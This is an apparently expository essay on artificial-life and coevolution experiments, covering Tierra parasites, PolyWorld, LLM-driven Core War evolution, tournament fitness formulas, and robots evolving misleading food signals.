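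Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray put a parasite between two of them, it reproduced briefly and then disappeared, but it survived indefinitely with the ancestor as host. In some evolving populations, 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. A 51-instruction parasite eventually overcame this resistance. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction programs against the same resistant host, and none could invade.

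Hyper-parasites went beyond resisting parasites and took over their processors. The one Ray analysed differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, but two changes explain how it does this. When a parasite executes the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control passes to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite's code. The hyper-parasite's code then measures the hyper-parasite again and stores its location and length in the registers of the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

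Hyper-parasitism is a lethal strategy because it stops the parasite from reproducing, even though it leaves the parasite's code unchanged. Imp did much the same to Dwarf, but a person wrote Imp. Hyper-parasites evolved without any reward for attacking, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

The attack probably adds slightly to a hyper-parasite's own work. The ancestor executed 839 instructions to make its first copy, including those for measuring itself, and 813 for each later copy, when it did not measure itself again. If a hyper-parasite needs about as many instructions to measure itself, doing so every time adds roughly 3 percent to the work of each copy. A captured processor easily makes up for this by producing more hyper-parasites. The attack therefore increases the attacker's number of copies, which makes it selfish harm rather than spite by that measure.

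It is less clear whether the capture is deceptive. The parasite responds to a marker pattern, and its response helps the hyper-parasite at the parasite's expense. However, the ancestor used a marker to find its own copying routine before parasites existed, so selection need not have favoured the marker for its effect on parasites. It may have favoured only the changes to the code that the parasite executes after finding the marker.

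Without parasites, the surviving programs were genetically similar, which Ray suggests allowed cooperation to evolve. To return to its own beginning, a 61-instruction social program jumps to a pattern at the end of a program. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at that neighbour's end, and execution continues into the first program's beginning. Without such a neighbour, the program cannot reproduce. Cheaters of 27 instructions later occupied the memory between these programs and captured execution as it passed. This at least interrupts a victim's copying, but Ray does not report that cheaters eliminated the social programs the way hyper-parasites had eliminated parasites.

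The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions. Ray supports several of its steps by putting particular programs together and observing which survived. This is better evidence than the order in which the programs appeared. The effect of write protection is less certain. Tierra's rules explain why its programs could not kill by overwriting, but Tierra also differs from Core War in its language, its reaper and the origin of its programs. Comparing the two systems therefore cannot show how much each difference affected what evolved.

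Parasites could also increase the number of surviving types. Ray placed self-copying programs of twenty different lengths in one memory, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with a 45-instruction parasite added at the start, sixteen lengths remained, including the parasite's. Many programs also improved without exploiting others. One lineage evolved a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with the ancestor's 839.

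Kumar and colleagues note that a later system, Avida, gives each program its own private address space. Programs therefore cannot borrow a neighbour's copying routine, as Tierra's parasites did, but they can still compete for resources. Discover (2005) describes Avida worlds in which programs replicated faster if they performed operations on numbers that the system supplied. Researchers then limited the numbers and divided them into separate supplies, each usable for only one kind of operation. Programs got less benefit from a supply the faster they used it up. At intermediate supply levels, three or four types of program coexisted, each specialising in one or a few operations.

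### PolyWorld and the story of the edible children

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a simulation from the early 1990s in which organisms can kill one another. They move across flat ground and have simple colour vision. A neural network controls their seven actions, which include eating, mating and fighting. Food grows on the ground, and every action uses energy, even eating.

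Yaeger gave each organism two stores of energy, and attacks reduce only one, which he calls health. An organism can attack any other that overlaps it. The damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and health, and on how strongly its network activates fighting. When a victim's health reaches zero, it dies and becomes food containing the energy left in its other store. Killing can be selfish harm, because the attacker may recover more energy from the carcass than it spent on the attack.

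Most runs began with a temporary fitness function that helped populations become established. It rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full life span and dying with energy in reserve, but not fighting. Once a population could maintain its numbers through births, Yaeger's program stopped creating organisms, and selection depended only on survival and reproduction.

One type of agent that evolved repeatedly stayed close to its parents and offspring. These agents mated with each other, fought, killed each other and ate the dead, and Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". They were most common when newborns started with energy that their parents did not have to give up. After Yaeger required parents to give their offspring some of their own energy, such groups appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

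*How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post about programs that satisfy a goal in unintended ways, gives a well-known version of this story. It describes a species that used no energy to give birth, so it sat still and spent most of its time producing children, which it could eat or use as mates to produce more. But when Yaeger stopped dead organisms from leaving any food, groups of this type still evolved. He concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by.

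This result explains the crowding better than it explains the fighting. Yaeger does not compare how often organisms fought with and without carcasses to eat, so killing may have become less common while other behaviour stayed the same. He also studied fighting in other worlds mostly by eye. In a world where organisms died if they crossed the edge, he watched waves of more and less aggressive behaviour spread through local populations. In other simulations, some organisms evolved to flee when attacked, and others to fight back.

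Deception was possible in PolyWorld too. One gene controlled the green part of an organism's colour, which other organisms could see. A harmless species could therefore have evolved to resemble a dangerous one, or an organism could have attracted mates by taking on the colour of food. Yaeger had observed neither. Organisms could also brighten a patch on their front, but he had neither looked for nor found evidence that they used it to communicate.

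The absence of mimicry in PolyWorld is weak evidence that deception is hard to evolve. The four simplest types of organism could have behaved as they did without vision, and a false colour has no effect on an organism that does not respond to colours. Attacks do not depend on a response to colour, since an organism only has to overlap its victim.

### A language model as the source of mutations

Kumar and colleagues returned to Core War with a different solution to the problem of broken mutations. Their method, Digital Red Queen, uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The model's instructions included a short Redcode manual and some example programs. To produce a mutation, they gave the model an existing warrior and told it to make changes that might improve performance. Selection acts only on the warriors, and the model does not learn from the battles.

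A run starts with one warrior. In the first round, the method evolves a second warrior to defeat it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior to defeat the starting warrior and every previous champion. These opponents never change, so the method is simpler than full coevolution.

Within a round, the MAP-Elites algorithm sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. Each cell holds one warrior, and a new warrior replaces it only by scoring higher. This keeps unusual warriors that may lead to better ones later. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, performance fell.

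The researchers averaged each score over 20 battles of up to 80,000 steps, with random starting positions. They had to adapt the simulator to handle unexpected behaviour in the generated code, such as calculations that produced extremely large numbers.

### What a kill is worth

The fitness function divides a fixed number of units among the warriors that are still running. If *N* warriors fight for *T* steps, warrior *i* receives

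*F*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>τ=1…T</sub> (*N*/*T*) × *A*<sub>i</sub>(τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>j</sub>(τ)

Here *A*<sub>i</sub>(τ) is 1 if warrior *i* is alive at step τ and 0 otherwise, and the sum in the denominator is the number of living warriors. The living warriors therefore share *N*/*T* units equally at each step.

If two warriors both survive to the end, each receives 1 unit. If one kills the other halfway through, each has already received half a unit, and the survivor gets the remaining unit, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

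With four warriors, an immediate kill leaves three to share 4 units, so each survivor's score rises from 1 to 4/3. The killer gains no lead over the other two survivors. With *N* warriors, the first kill adds 1/(*N* − 1) to each survivor's score, the same dilution that limits spite in large groups. Each further kill adds more. A second immediate kill would raise the killer's score to 2, and a third would give it all 4 units.

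Any warrior that survives the four-way battle benefits from another's death, even if a third warrior did the killing. But in Digital Red Queen, candidates do not compete for places with the warriors in their own battle. Each candidate fights the earlier champions separately, and the algorithm compares its score with that of the warrior already in its cell of the grid.

Suppose two candidates each survive a battle against the same three champions. One immediately kills a champion and scores 4/3, while the other kills nobody and scores 1, with no other deaths in either battle. If both candidates belong in the same cell, the algorithm keeps the killer. The two surviving champions also gain from the death, but the second candidate does not. Selection favours killing here because the formula rewards it directly, so the killing is selfish harm.

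Kumar and colleagues suggest an extension in which many warriors would evolve together in a shared environment. This could change the result, because the killer would compete with the bystanders for places, as forager A did, even if the formula stayed the same.

### Specialists, general fighters and cycles

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model defeated an average of 1.7 percent of them. Sets of eight generated warriors could defeat 22.1 percent, where a human-written warrior counted as defeated if any member of the set beat it.

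Evolution did far better. Together, the evolved warriors defeated 89.1 percent of the human-written ones and defeated or tied with 96.3 percent, again counting the best result any of them got against each opponent. But the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 percent. Evolution could usually find a program to match a given known opponent, but most of these programs did poorly against the others.

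Training against a series of opponents made warriors more broadly capable. Kumar and colleagues started runs from 96 different human-written warriors and tested the resulting champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of them. One warrior defeated about 80 percent, but Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of strong performance, not a typical result.

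Warriors from separate runs also became more similar in their results against the human opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. This trend was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could see it only by combining many runs. Their model for predicting a warrior's breadth of ability from its code explained 46 percent of the variation.

The most successful warriors tended to start many processes and use little memory. An opponent has to stop every process to kill a warrior, so starting more of them helps protect it. The fitness function rewards both survival and killing, and the final scores do not separate the two. Kumar and colleagues also averaged these results over battles with different opponents, and describe the averages as only a rough guide.

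Kumar and colleagues' experiment is much weaker evidence than Tierra about how killing originates, because the model's instructions described the game and the fitness function rewarded eliminating opponents. The experiment shows that evolution can make such attacks more effective once killing is already an aim. In Tierra, Ray rewarded nothing and blocked the simplest way to destroy another program, yet hyper-parasites still evolved.

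Scoring warriors by their results against each other can also hide a lack of overall progress. Warrior A may defeat B, and B may defeat C, while C defeats A. Kumar and colleagues counted such cycles among their champions and found 77 percent fewer when each new warrior trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. Average performance against human-written warriors improved over the rounds even when training used only the latest champion.

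## Tournament evolution in the 1990s: what winning measures and what it hides

Once nearly all agents pass a fixed test, it no longer separates better agents from worse ones, and selection has little to act on. Opponents that also evolve can keep producing new difficulties, and the experimenter does not have to define skill in advance. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* adds that agents cannot learn tricks that work only against a fixed expert, because each test is unique. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) argue similarly, in machine learning terms, that agents with conflicting goals generate a large and varied supply of training data for one another, and sometimes a useful progression from easy tasks to hard ones.

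### Sorting networks and the lists that defeat them

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tested this idea on a problem with a known record. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the items at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list of a given length with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of sixteen numbers, Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Other researchers reduced the number to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis wrote.

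Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 comparisons. He started them with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share, so evolution had to find only the rest. He scored each network by the proportion of test lists it sorted correctly, kept the better half and bred neighbours with each other. The best network from these runs used 65 comparisons.

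He saw two reasons for the disappointing result. The population settled on reasonable designs that could not improve without first getting worse. And after a few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish the better networks.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too, by adding a second population to the grid, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same location failed to sort. (Ray's summary simplifies this by having single lists compete.) When a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed its flaw spread after it, so no flaw could stay common among the networks for long. Runs without parasites tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but runs with them showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands. The best network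 now used 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

Hillis states that parasites gave consistently better and faster results, but he gives comparator counts only for the best network from each method. He also tried changing the tests over time and across the grid by means other than parasites, but does not report how well this worked. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing the tests than for evolving them.

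Winning was a good measure of skill in Hillis's sorting experiment because the parasites were sets of test lists, which could succeed only by exposing a real flaw in a network. Hillis could also check a network without any opponents, since one that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers. Neither safeguard exists when the opponents are simulated bodies that can push each other.

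### Creatures competing for a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims published an experiment in which simulated creatures competed for a cube. Their bodies consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, and evolution altered both the bodies and the networks that controlled their muscles. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. Sims then measured the distance from the nearest part of each creature to the cube's centre. If these distances were *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, the first creature's fitness was

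*f*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)/(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)

The two creatures' scores always added up to 2, so a tie gave each of them 1. If both touched the cube, Sims adjusted the distances to favour the one that surrounded it more.

The formula simplifies to 2*d*<sub>2</sub>/(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>), so only the ratio of the distances matters. The table applies this to a creature that would otherwise finish 1 unit from the cube, with its opponent 3 units away.

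| What the creature does | Own distance | Opponent's distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Moves closer to the cube | 1/3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Pushes the opponent away | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Pushes the opponent away but loses ground | 2 | 9 | 1.64 |

Pushing the opponent from 3 units to 9 units away from the cube raises the creature's fitness exactly as much as cutting its own distance to a third. In the last row, the creature ends up farther from the cube than if it had left its opponent alone, yet its fitness still rises. This push counts as spite if the absolute score is the creature's own distance to the cube.

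This reward came from the scoring formula, not from competition for places in the next generation. Most of Sims's runs used two species, and each creature faced only the current champion of the other species. Sims kept the best fifth of each species and used their offspring to refill the species to a fixed size. Miconi and Channon point out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that creatures in this setup compete for survival only with members of their own species. Disabling the opponent therefore freed no place for the attacker's offspring. If the score had depended only on the creature's own distance from the cube, harming the opponent would have improved the score only when it helped the creature reach the cube.

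Sims wanted the score to reward keeping the opponent away from the cube, and several creatures evolved ways to do this. Some pushed the opponent back, and some covered the cube to block access. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. Another jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube. Others moved the cube and followed it. When Sims played the best creatures from many runs against each other, the most successful strategy was to bat the cube sideways with one arm and catch it with the other. The creature that did this fastest won.

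It is not clear how much of the pushing and blocking depended on the relative score. A creature may need to move a rival out of the way just to reach the cube, and Sims did not run a version of the contest that scored only a creature's own distance from it. He also judged the results by eye and picked examples to show the creatures' diversity, so his examples do not show how common attacks were.

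### Creatures that trade blows

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, rebuilt Sims's system and extended it to physical combat. When two bodies collide, they exert equal forces on each other, so if damage depended on force alone, a blow could hurt the attacker as much as the victim. In a contest between two agents, equal losses would give neither a lead, so selection would not favour hitting.

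Miconi made attacks worthwhile by favouring the aggressor. In the version he describes in *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008), the program assigns damage according to how much each colliding limb contributed to the occurrence and depth of the collision. A wide range of body shapes and ways of fighting evolved. Miconi presents them in pictures and words, which is good evidence of variety but not of how often each type appears. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether fighting would arise unprompted, because he designed the damage rule to encourage it.

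*Evosphere* (2008) describes a less controlled setting, in which creatures fight and evolve freely on the surface of a small simulated planet. This world has no tournament score to plot, so Miconi developed a statistic that detects adaptive evolution from genealogical records alone and used it to look for the start of adaptation.

### Measuring progress when both sides change

A tournament score may not show improvement. Under Sims's formula, two creatures that both finish 10 units from the cube score 1 each, as do two that both finish a tenth of a unit away. If two species improve at the same rate, their fitness curves stay flat. If one curve rises, either that species has improved or the other has become worse.

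In 1995 D. Cliff and G. F. Miller proposed a way round this, called "current individual versus ancestral opponents". The experimenter saves the best individual on each side in every generation. After the run, each saved individual plays the saved opponents from all earlier generations. Individuals from different generations can be compared by their results against the same saved opponent, because that opponent no longer changes. If a lineage is improving, its later individuals do better against that opponent than its earlier ones did. An individual from a lineage that is cycling through the same strategies may beat opponents from ten generations back and lose to those from forty generations back.

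Miconi and Channon used a version that needed less computation in their reconstruction of the cube contest. They sampled 25 champions from each side at regular intervals and played each one against all 25 from the other side. In runs with Sims's algorithm, it was hard to see any consistent advantage of later champions over earlier opponents. The advantage was clearer with their own algorithm, which replaces individuals one at a time after a set number of defeats.

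An agent that beats old opponents may still lose to new ones. Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better than one's predecessors against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. Natural selection acts only on local progress. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), earlier competitive experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and most ended in cycles of abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared four methods and found global progress with one, which they call Generalist.

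Playing agents from separate runs against each other is a partial check on global progress, since these agents have no shared history. Miconi and Channon did this to compare their algorithm with Sims's, using 12 runs of each and 288 contests at every stage. At first, their algorithm won by a wide margin. After they made selection harsher in both algorithms and simplified the creatures' sensors, Sims's produced strong creatures sooner, and theirs eventually caught up. A ranking of two methods can therefore depend heavily on settings unrelated to the contest itself.

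### How agents can keep winning without improving

R. A. Watson and J. B. Pollack studied these failures in 2001 with games so simple that an observer can see each player's true ability. Each player is a set of numbers, and higher numbers are better. In one version, the program compares two players on the number where they differ least, and the player with the higher value wins.

Suppose the champion is (4, 5). A challenger with (1, 6) beats it, because their second numbers are closer together than their first, and 6 is higher than 5. A player with (2, 4) then beats the new champion, because their first numbers are closer and 2 is higher than 1. After two victories, the champion is worse than the original on both numbers. The original could return and beat it, restarting the cycle.

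In Miconi and Channon's early runs of Sims's algorithm, both species would evolve reasonably good methods, and then a simple creature would appear that exploited one weakness of the other species' current champion. Because fitness depended only on results against that champion, the simple creature became champion of its own species, and evolution had to start again almost from scratch.

The champion's weakness was often in its sensors. Some creatures moved well only if the opponent was where their sensors normally detected it, so an opponent could disrupt them by lying still or falling over. If a habit of lying still spread because it disrupted rivals, it fits the definition of deception, although nothing suggests that these creatures evolved a special signal. Miconi and Channon identified the problem by watching contests and did not test whether the habit would spread against rivals without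 sensors. When they removed some of the sensors, the problem became much less frequent, but they changed the selection method at the same time.

Overspecialisation is a slower kind of failure. Sato and Arita, in *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, use "focusing" for the ability of coevolving opponents to test each other's weak points. Opponents that all fight in the same way test only some of an agent's abilities. For example, if every opponent in the cube contest relies on speed, selection will refine speed but won't remove mutations that weaken a creature's grip on the cube. A slow opponent with a strong grip could then defeat the whole population. One of Sims's creatures was overspecialised. It could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a large margin, but it tended to lose to faster ones.

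Selection can also stop working when one side becomes too good. In an early version of Miconi and Channon's algorithm, one species developed a fairly effective method while the other was still poorly adapted, and soon every member of the weaker species lost every contest. A creature that nearly reached the cube got the same result as one that never moved, so the weaker species changed only by chance. Researchers call this loss of gradient, or disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses it by moderating the parasites' virulence.

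Sims's algorithm largely avoided the problem because it scored the margin of defeat and compared creatures that had faced the same opponent. Against an opponent that finishes 1 unit from the cube, a creature 3 units away scores 0.5 and one 9 units away scores 0.2, whereas both would score 0 if only wins counted.

The margin score helps a weak species improve, but it also rewards a strong one for unnecessary harm. A creature 1 unit from the cube has already beaten an opponent 3 units away. Pushing that opponent to 9 units away would gain nothing if only wins counted, but it raises the creature's margin score by 0.3. Even if only wins counted, harm could still help a creature that is slightly behind, because one push can turn a loss into a win.

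Opponents can also settle into a routine that protects both. S. G. Ficici and J. B. Pollack described such mediocre stable states in 1998. Suppose two weak chess programs repeat their opening moves until the game is a draw, which gives each half a point. A mutant that plays on gets into positions it handles badly and loses more often than it wins. Selection removes the mutant, so neither side ever faces a difficult endgame. The programs are in effect colluding, and their steady scores look the same as those of two equally matched experts.

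### Choosing more informative opponents

In 1997 C. D. Rosin and R. K. Belew published three methods for making competition more informative. They used Hillis's terms, "hosts" for the agents they wanted to improve and "parasites" for the opponents that tested them. According to course slides by Hester, Rosin and Belew tested the methods on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, and stopped when play was perfect. These games therefore had an absolute standard for judging the result.

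Competitive fitness sharing makes each parasite worth one point, split equally among the hosts that beat it. Suppose four hosts each beat parasites 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth host beats only parasite 4. The fifth host ranks last by number of wins, with one win to the others' three. With sharing, it receives a whole point, while the others receive three quarters of a point each. Selection then preserves a rare ability that might later combine with the common ones, which makes overspecialisation less likely. However, sharing cannot restore a lost gradient, because if no host beats any parasite there are no points to share.

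Shared sampling reduces the number of games by playing hosts against a small sample of parasites instead of all of them. A small random sample may contain several parasites that test the same weakness, so the method builds the sample one parasite at a time, using results from the previous generation. It first picks the parasite that beat the most hosts. It then scores the remaining parasites by the hosts they beat, giving less credit for a host that a parasite already in the sample also beat.

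For example, parasite 1 beats hosts A, B, C and D, parasite 2 beats A, B and C, and parasite 3 beats E and F. Parasite 1 enters the sample first. Each of parasite 2's victories then counts for half, which gives it 1.5 points, while parasite 3 keeps its 2 points. Parasite 3 enters next, despite having fewer victories, because it exposes weaknesses that parasite 1 does not.

The hall of fame addresses forgetting by saving the champion of every generation and testing new agents against a random selection of these champions as well as current opponents. An agent that beats the latest champion by a trick but loses to most earlier ones no longer scores well, so cycles are harder to sustain. Digital Red Queen keeps a growing list of past champions for the same purpose.

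As the hall of fame grows, current opponents matter less, and selection adapts agents more to the history of one particular run. Miconi and Channon report that in S. Nolfi and D. Floreano's more complex experiments, agents evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors but did worse when they met agents evolved without one. The hall of fame had produced more historical progress but, at least against those opponents, less general ability.

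All three methods improve the measurement of skill, but none by itself removes the reward for harming opponents. Suppose a creature in Sims's contest finishes 1 unit from the cube and each of ten past champions finishes 3 units away. If the creature can push every champion back to 9 units, its average score rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Because the push works against many opponents, testing against the hall of fame makes selection favour it more reliably.

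Competitive fitness sharing can even create a new reason to harm others. In the example with five hosts, suppose one of the four similar hosts stops beating its three parasites. The remaining three divide those points among themselves, so each one's score rises from three quarters of a point to one point, although none of them has improved. This is harmless as long as hosts meet only parasites, but if hosts shared an arena, one could raise its score by making a similar host lose.

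## Robots that misled rivals about food, 2007 to 2011

The tournaments of the 1990s directly rewarded a creature for its opponent's failure. A research group in Lausanne later found that robots could evolve misleading behaviour even when each was scored only on its own feeding. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) let colonies of simulated robots search for food and gave each robot a light that the others could see. They tested when evolution would produce signals that help others find food but somewhat disadvantage the signaller. Such signals evolved in three of the four treatments. In the fourth, the ability to signal made the colonies worse at foraging.

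### Eight feeding places for ten robots

Each colony of ten robots started at random positions in a square arena three metres wide. Food lay towards one corner and poison towards the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could see them from anywhere in the arena but could not tell them apart at a distance. The floor was grey around the food and black around the poison, but a robot could sense the colour only after driving onto it.

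A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 cycles of 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, a robot gained one point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot's score was its total over ten trials. At most eight robots could fit around the food, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from it.

Each robot could also light up a blue ring around its body, which the others saw through 360-degree cameras. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but a robot that lit up at the food might attract others and lose its place to them.

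A network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two inputs registered contact with food or poison and then faded by 5 percent per cycle, which gave the robot a short memory. The other eight measured red and blue light in four directions. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third turned the blue light on whenever its value was above zero. The genome consisted of 30 numbers, one for each connection between an input and an output. A negative number on the connection from the food input to the light output would tend to turn the light off while the robot fed, which could be enough to hide the food.

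### Relatedness and the level of selection

Floreano and colleagues varied both the relatedness of colony members and the level of selection. Some colonies had ten clones, and others had ten unrelated robots grouped at random. Under individual selection, the program ranked all 1,000 robots by their own scores and used the best 200 as parents. Under colony selection, it ranked the 100 colonies by their average scores and used all 200 robots from the best 20 as parents. The researchers did 20 independent runs of each of the four combinations, with each run starting from random genomes and lasting 500 generations.

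The researchers compared each treatment with control runs in which they had disabled the blue lights, because robots in the four treatments performed differently even without signals. Among the controls, clones under colony selection did best and unrelated robots under colony selection did worst. According to Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, working lights raised average performance by between 7.1 and 16.7 percent in three treatments and lowered it by 4.7 percent in the fourth.

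| Colony members | Parents of the next generation | Effect of lights on performance | Where robots tended to light up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | All robots in the best 20 colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Best 200 robots | Higher | Near food in some runs, near poison in others |
| Unrelated | All robots in the best 20 colonies | Higher | Near food in some runs, near poison in others |
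| Unrelated | Best 200 robots | Lower | Far from food |

Among clones under colony selection, robots approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked the food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked the poison. Robots that marked the food scored about 30 percent higher than those that marked the poison. Yet none of the poison-marking runs switched to marking food during the last 200 generations. A mutant that lights up at the food drives away colony-mates that have evolved to avoid blue light. Four runs did switch in the other two cooperative treatments, where robots lit up at poison much less consistently.

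An example shows why only one treatment produced misleading lights. Suppose six robots reach the food with 30 seconds left, while the other four are still searching. If the six keep their lights off and nobody else finds the food, those six earn 600 points each, and the colony averages 360 points per robot. If their lights bring in the other four, all ten robots share eight places and average 480 points each.

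An unrelated robot under individual selection therefore loses 120 points by lighting up. Under colony selection, lighting up raises the colony's average score, which the program uses to rank it. Clones under individual selection also benefit from lighting up, because all ten carry the same genome and start each of their ten trials at random positions. A robot that reaches the food early in one trial may still be searching for it in the next, so the clones' total scores tend towards the colony average.

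All four treatments used relative selection. In the two with individual selection, the program ranked and copied robots by the same rule, but clones evolved helpful signals and unrelated robots did not. Copying only the highest-ranked robots was therefore not enough to make misleading signals evolve.

### An honest cue that robots came to exploit

In all 20 runs with unrelated robots under individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of those runs, other robots still tended to approach the lights, although one would expect robots to ignore or avoid such lights.

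Floreano and colleagues explain this by the order in which the behaviours evolved. At first, random genomes made the robots light up anywhere. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and blue light became brightest at the food. Robots that approached blue light then found food sooner, so attraction to it spread. A robot could benefit from a misleading light only after this attraction had evolved.

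Biologists call the early light a cue, a by-product of behaviour that happens to be informative, whereas a signal has evolved because of its effect on others. Mitri points out that without cues the origin of signals is something of a paradox, because an animal gains nothing by signalling if nobody responds, and nobody can respond if nobody signals. The robots' crowding at the food supplied the information before selection had favoured supplying it.

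Two observations support this explanation. In a separate experiment, the program forced robots to light up at random, and they still evolved to approach blue light. In the original runs, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following lights had become less useful. Neither shows that selection favoured lighting up far from food as a lure, which Floreano and colleagues offer only as a potential explanation.

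### Selfish harm rather than spite

The Lausanne papers do not address whether the unrelated robots' behaviour was selfish or spiteful. The answer given here is an inference from the experiments' scoring and selection rules.

A robot that keeps others away from the food is less likely to lose its own place there, which raises its absolute score. Its colony-mates also score less, which could improve its rank. But the program compared each robot with 999 others, and only nine had shared its arena. If a robot takes *h* points from each of the nine, the mean score of its 999 competitors falls by 9*h*/999, or *h*/111. Under the condition for spite in a large population, selection would favor giving up one point only if each colony-mate lost more than 111.

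For example, a robot that left the food for ten seconds to lure others away would give up 200 points. To make up for this solely by lowering its colony-mates' scores, it would have to reduce each one by more than 22,200 points. A robot that spent all ten trials at the food would earn 12,000 points, and one that spent them all at the poison would lose 12,000. The lure would therefore have to bring each colony-mate's score from near the highest possible to near the lowest.

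Counting places among the parents leads to the same conclusion. On average, fewer than two of a robot's nine colony-mates would be among the best 200, which become parents. Ruining all nine would therefore free about two places, and the attacker would be one of nearly 800 robots that might fill them.

A robot gains far more by keeping a feeding place than by lowering its rivals' scores. Keeping a place it would otherwise have lost earns it 20 points a second. If it made each of its nine colony-mates lose 20 points a second without feeding any longer itself, its lead over the population's mean would grow by only 0.18 points a second. Since emitting light did not lower a robot's own score, selection on relative fitness could in theory slightly favour a misleading light that only harmed rivals. But this effect is about a hundredth of the value of a feeding place, so selfish harm is a much better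 explanation than spite.

A later paper from the same group, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), fits this reading. According to the paper, a robot that reveals the food is more likely to be pushed away from it, so among unrelated robots selection favoured unreliable signals that maximised each robot's own reproduction.

A direct test would be to make the food large enough for every robot. If robots misled each other only to protect their places at the food, misleading should then lose its advantage. The research group's signalling experiments did not test this, because the food in all of them was too small for all the robots.

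### How the robots came to hide food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. To find out how much blue light revealed about the food, they divided each robot's camera view into quarters and ranked these by the amount of blue light in them. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. If *p*<sub>q</sub> is the proportion of the time that the food lay in the quarter with rank *q*, the uncertainty about its direction is

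*H* = −Σ<sub>q=1…4</sub> *p*<sub>q</sub> ln *p*<sub>q</sub>

The maximum, *H*<sub>max</sub>, is ln 4, or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The amount of information is

*I* = (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*)/*H*<sub>max</sub>

*I* is 0 if the light gives no information about the direction of the food and 1 if it always shows the direction. If the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 percent of the time and in each of the other three 16 percent, *I* would be 0.12.

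When the program made robots light up at random half the time, blue light was more intense near the food in every generation after the second. From the tenth generation on, robots were significantly more likely to approach a light than to move away. On a scale from −1 (always retreating from a nearby lit robot) to 1 (always approaching), their average score over the rest of the experiment was 0.2.

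In a second experiment, the robots' use of their lights could evolve. Information again rose quickly as robots crowded around the food, and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It then fell sharply until about generation 46 as robots lit up less, especially near the food. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up there than near the poison or, with one exception, elsewhere in the arena.

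The light never became completely uninformative, however. Robots continued to approach it until the end of the experiment, although the average response after generation 36 was only 0.06. Mitri and colleagues argue that selection for hiding the food weakened as the robots hid it better. When blue light is a good guide to food, others approach it readily, and a robot that lights up while feeding soon has to compete for its place. Selection therefore favours staying dark. But as robots light up less at the food, following the light becomes less useful and the attraction weakens, so a robot that does light up there draws fewer rivals.

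The researchers tested this explanation by measuring how strongly selection acted against lighting up at the food. Selection was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation requires. But this supports the explanation only modestly, because the correlation averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

Weak selection would also allow robots to differ widely, and they did. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never lit up at the food, and 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, and slightly more than a third were over twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

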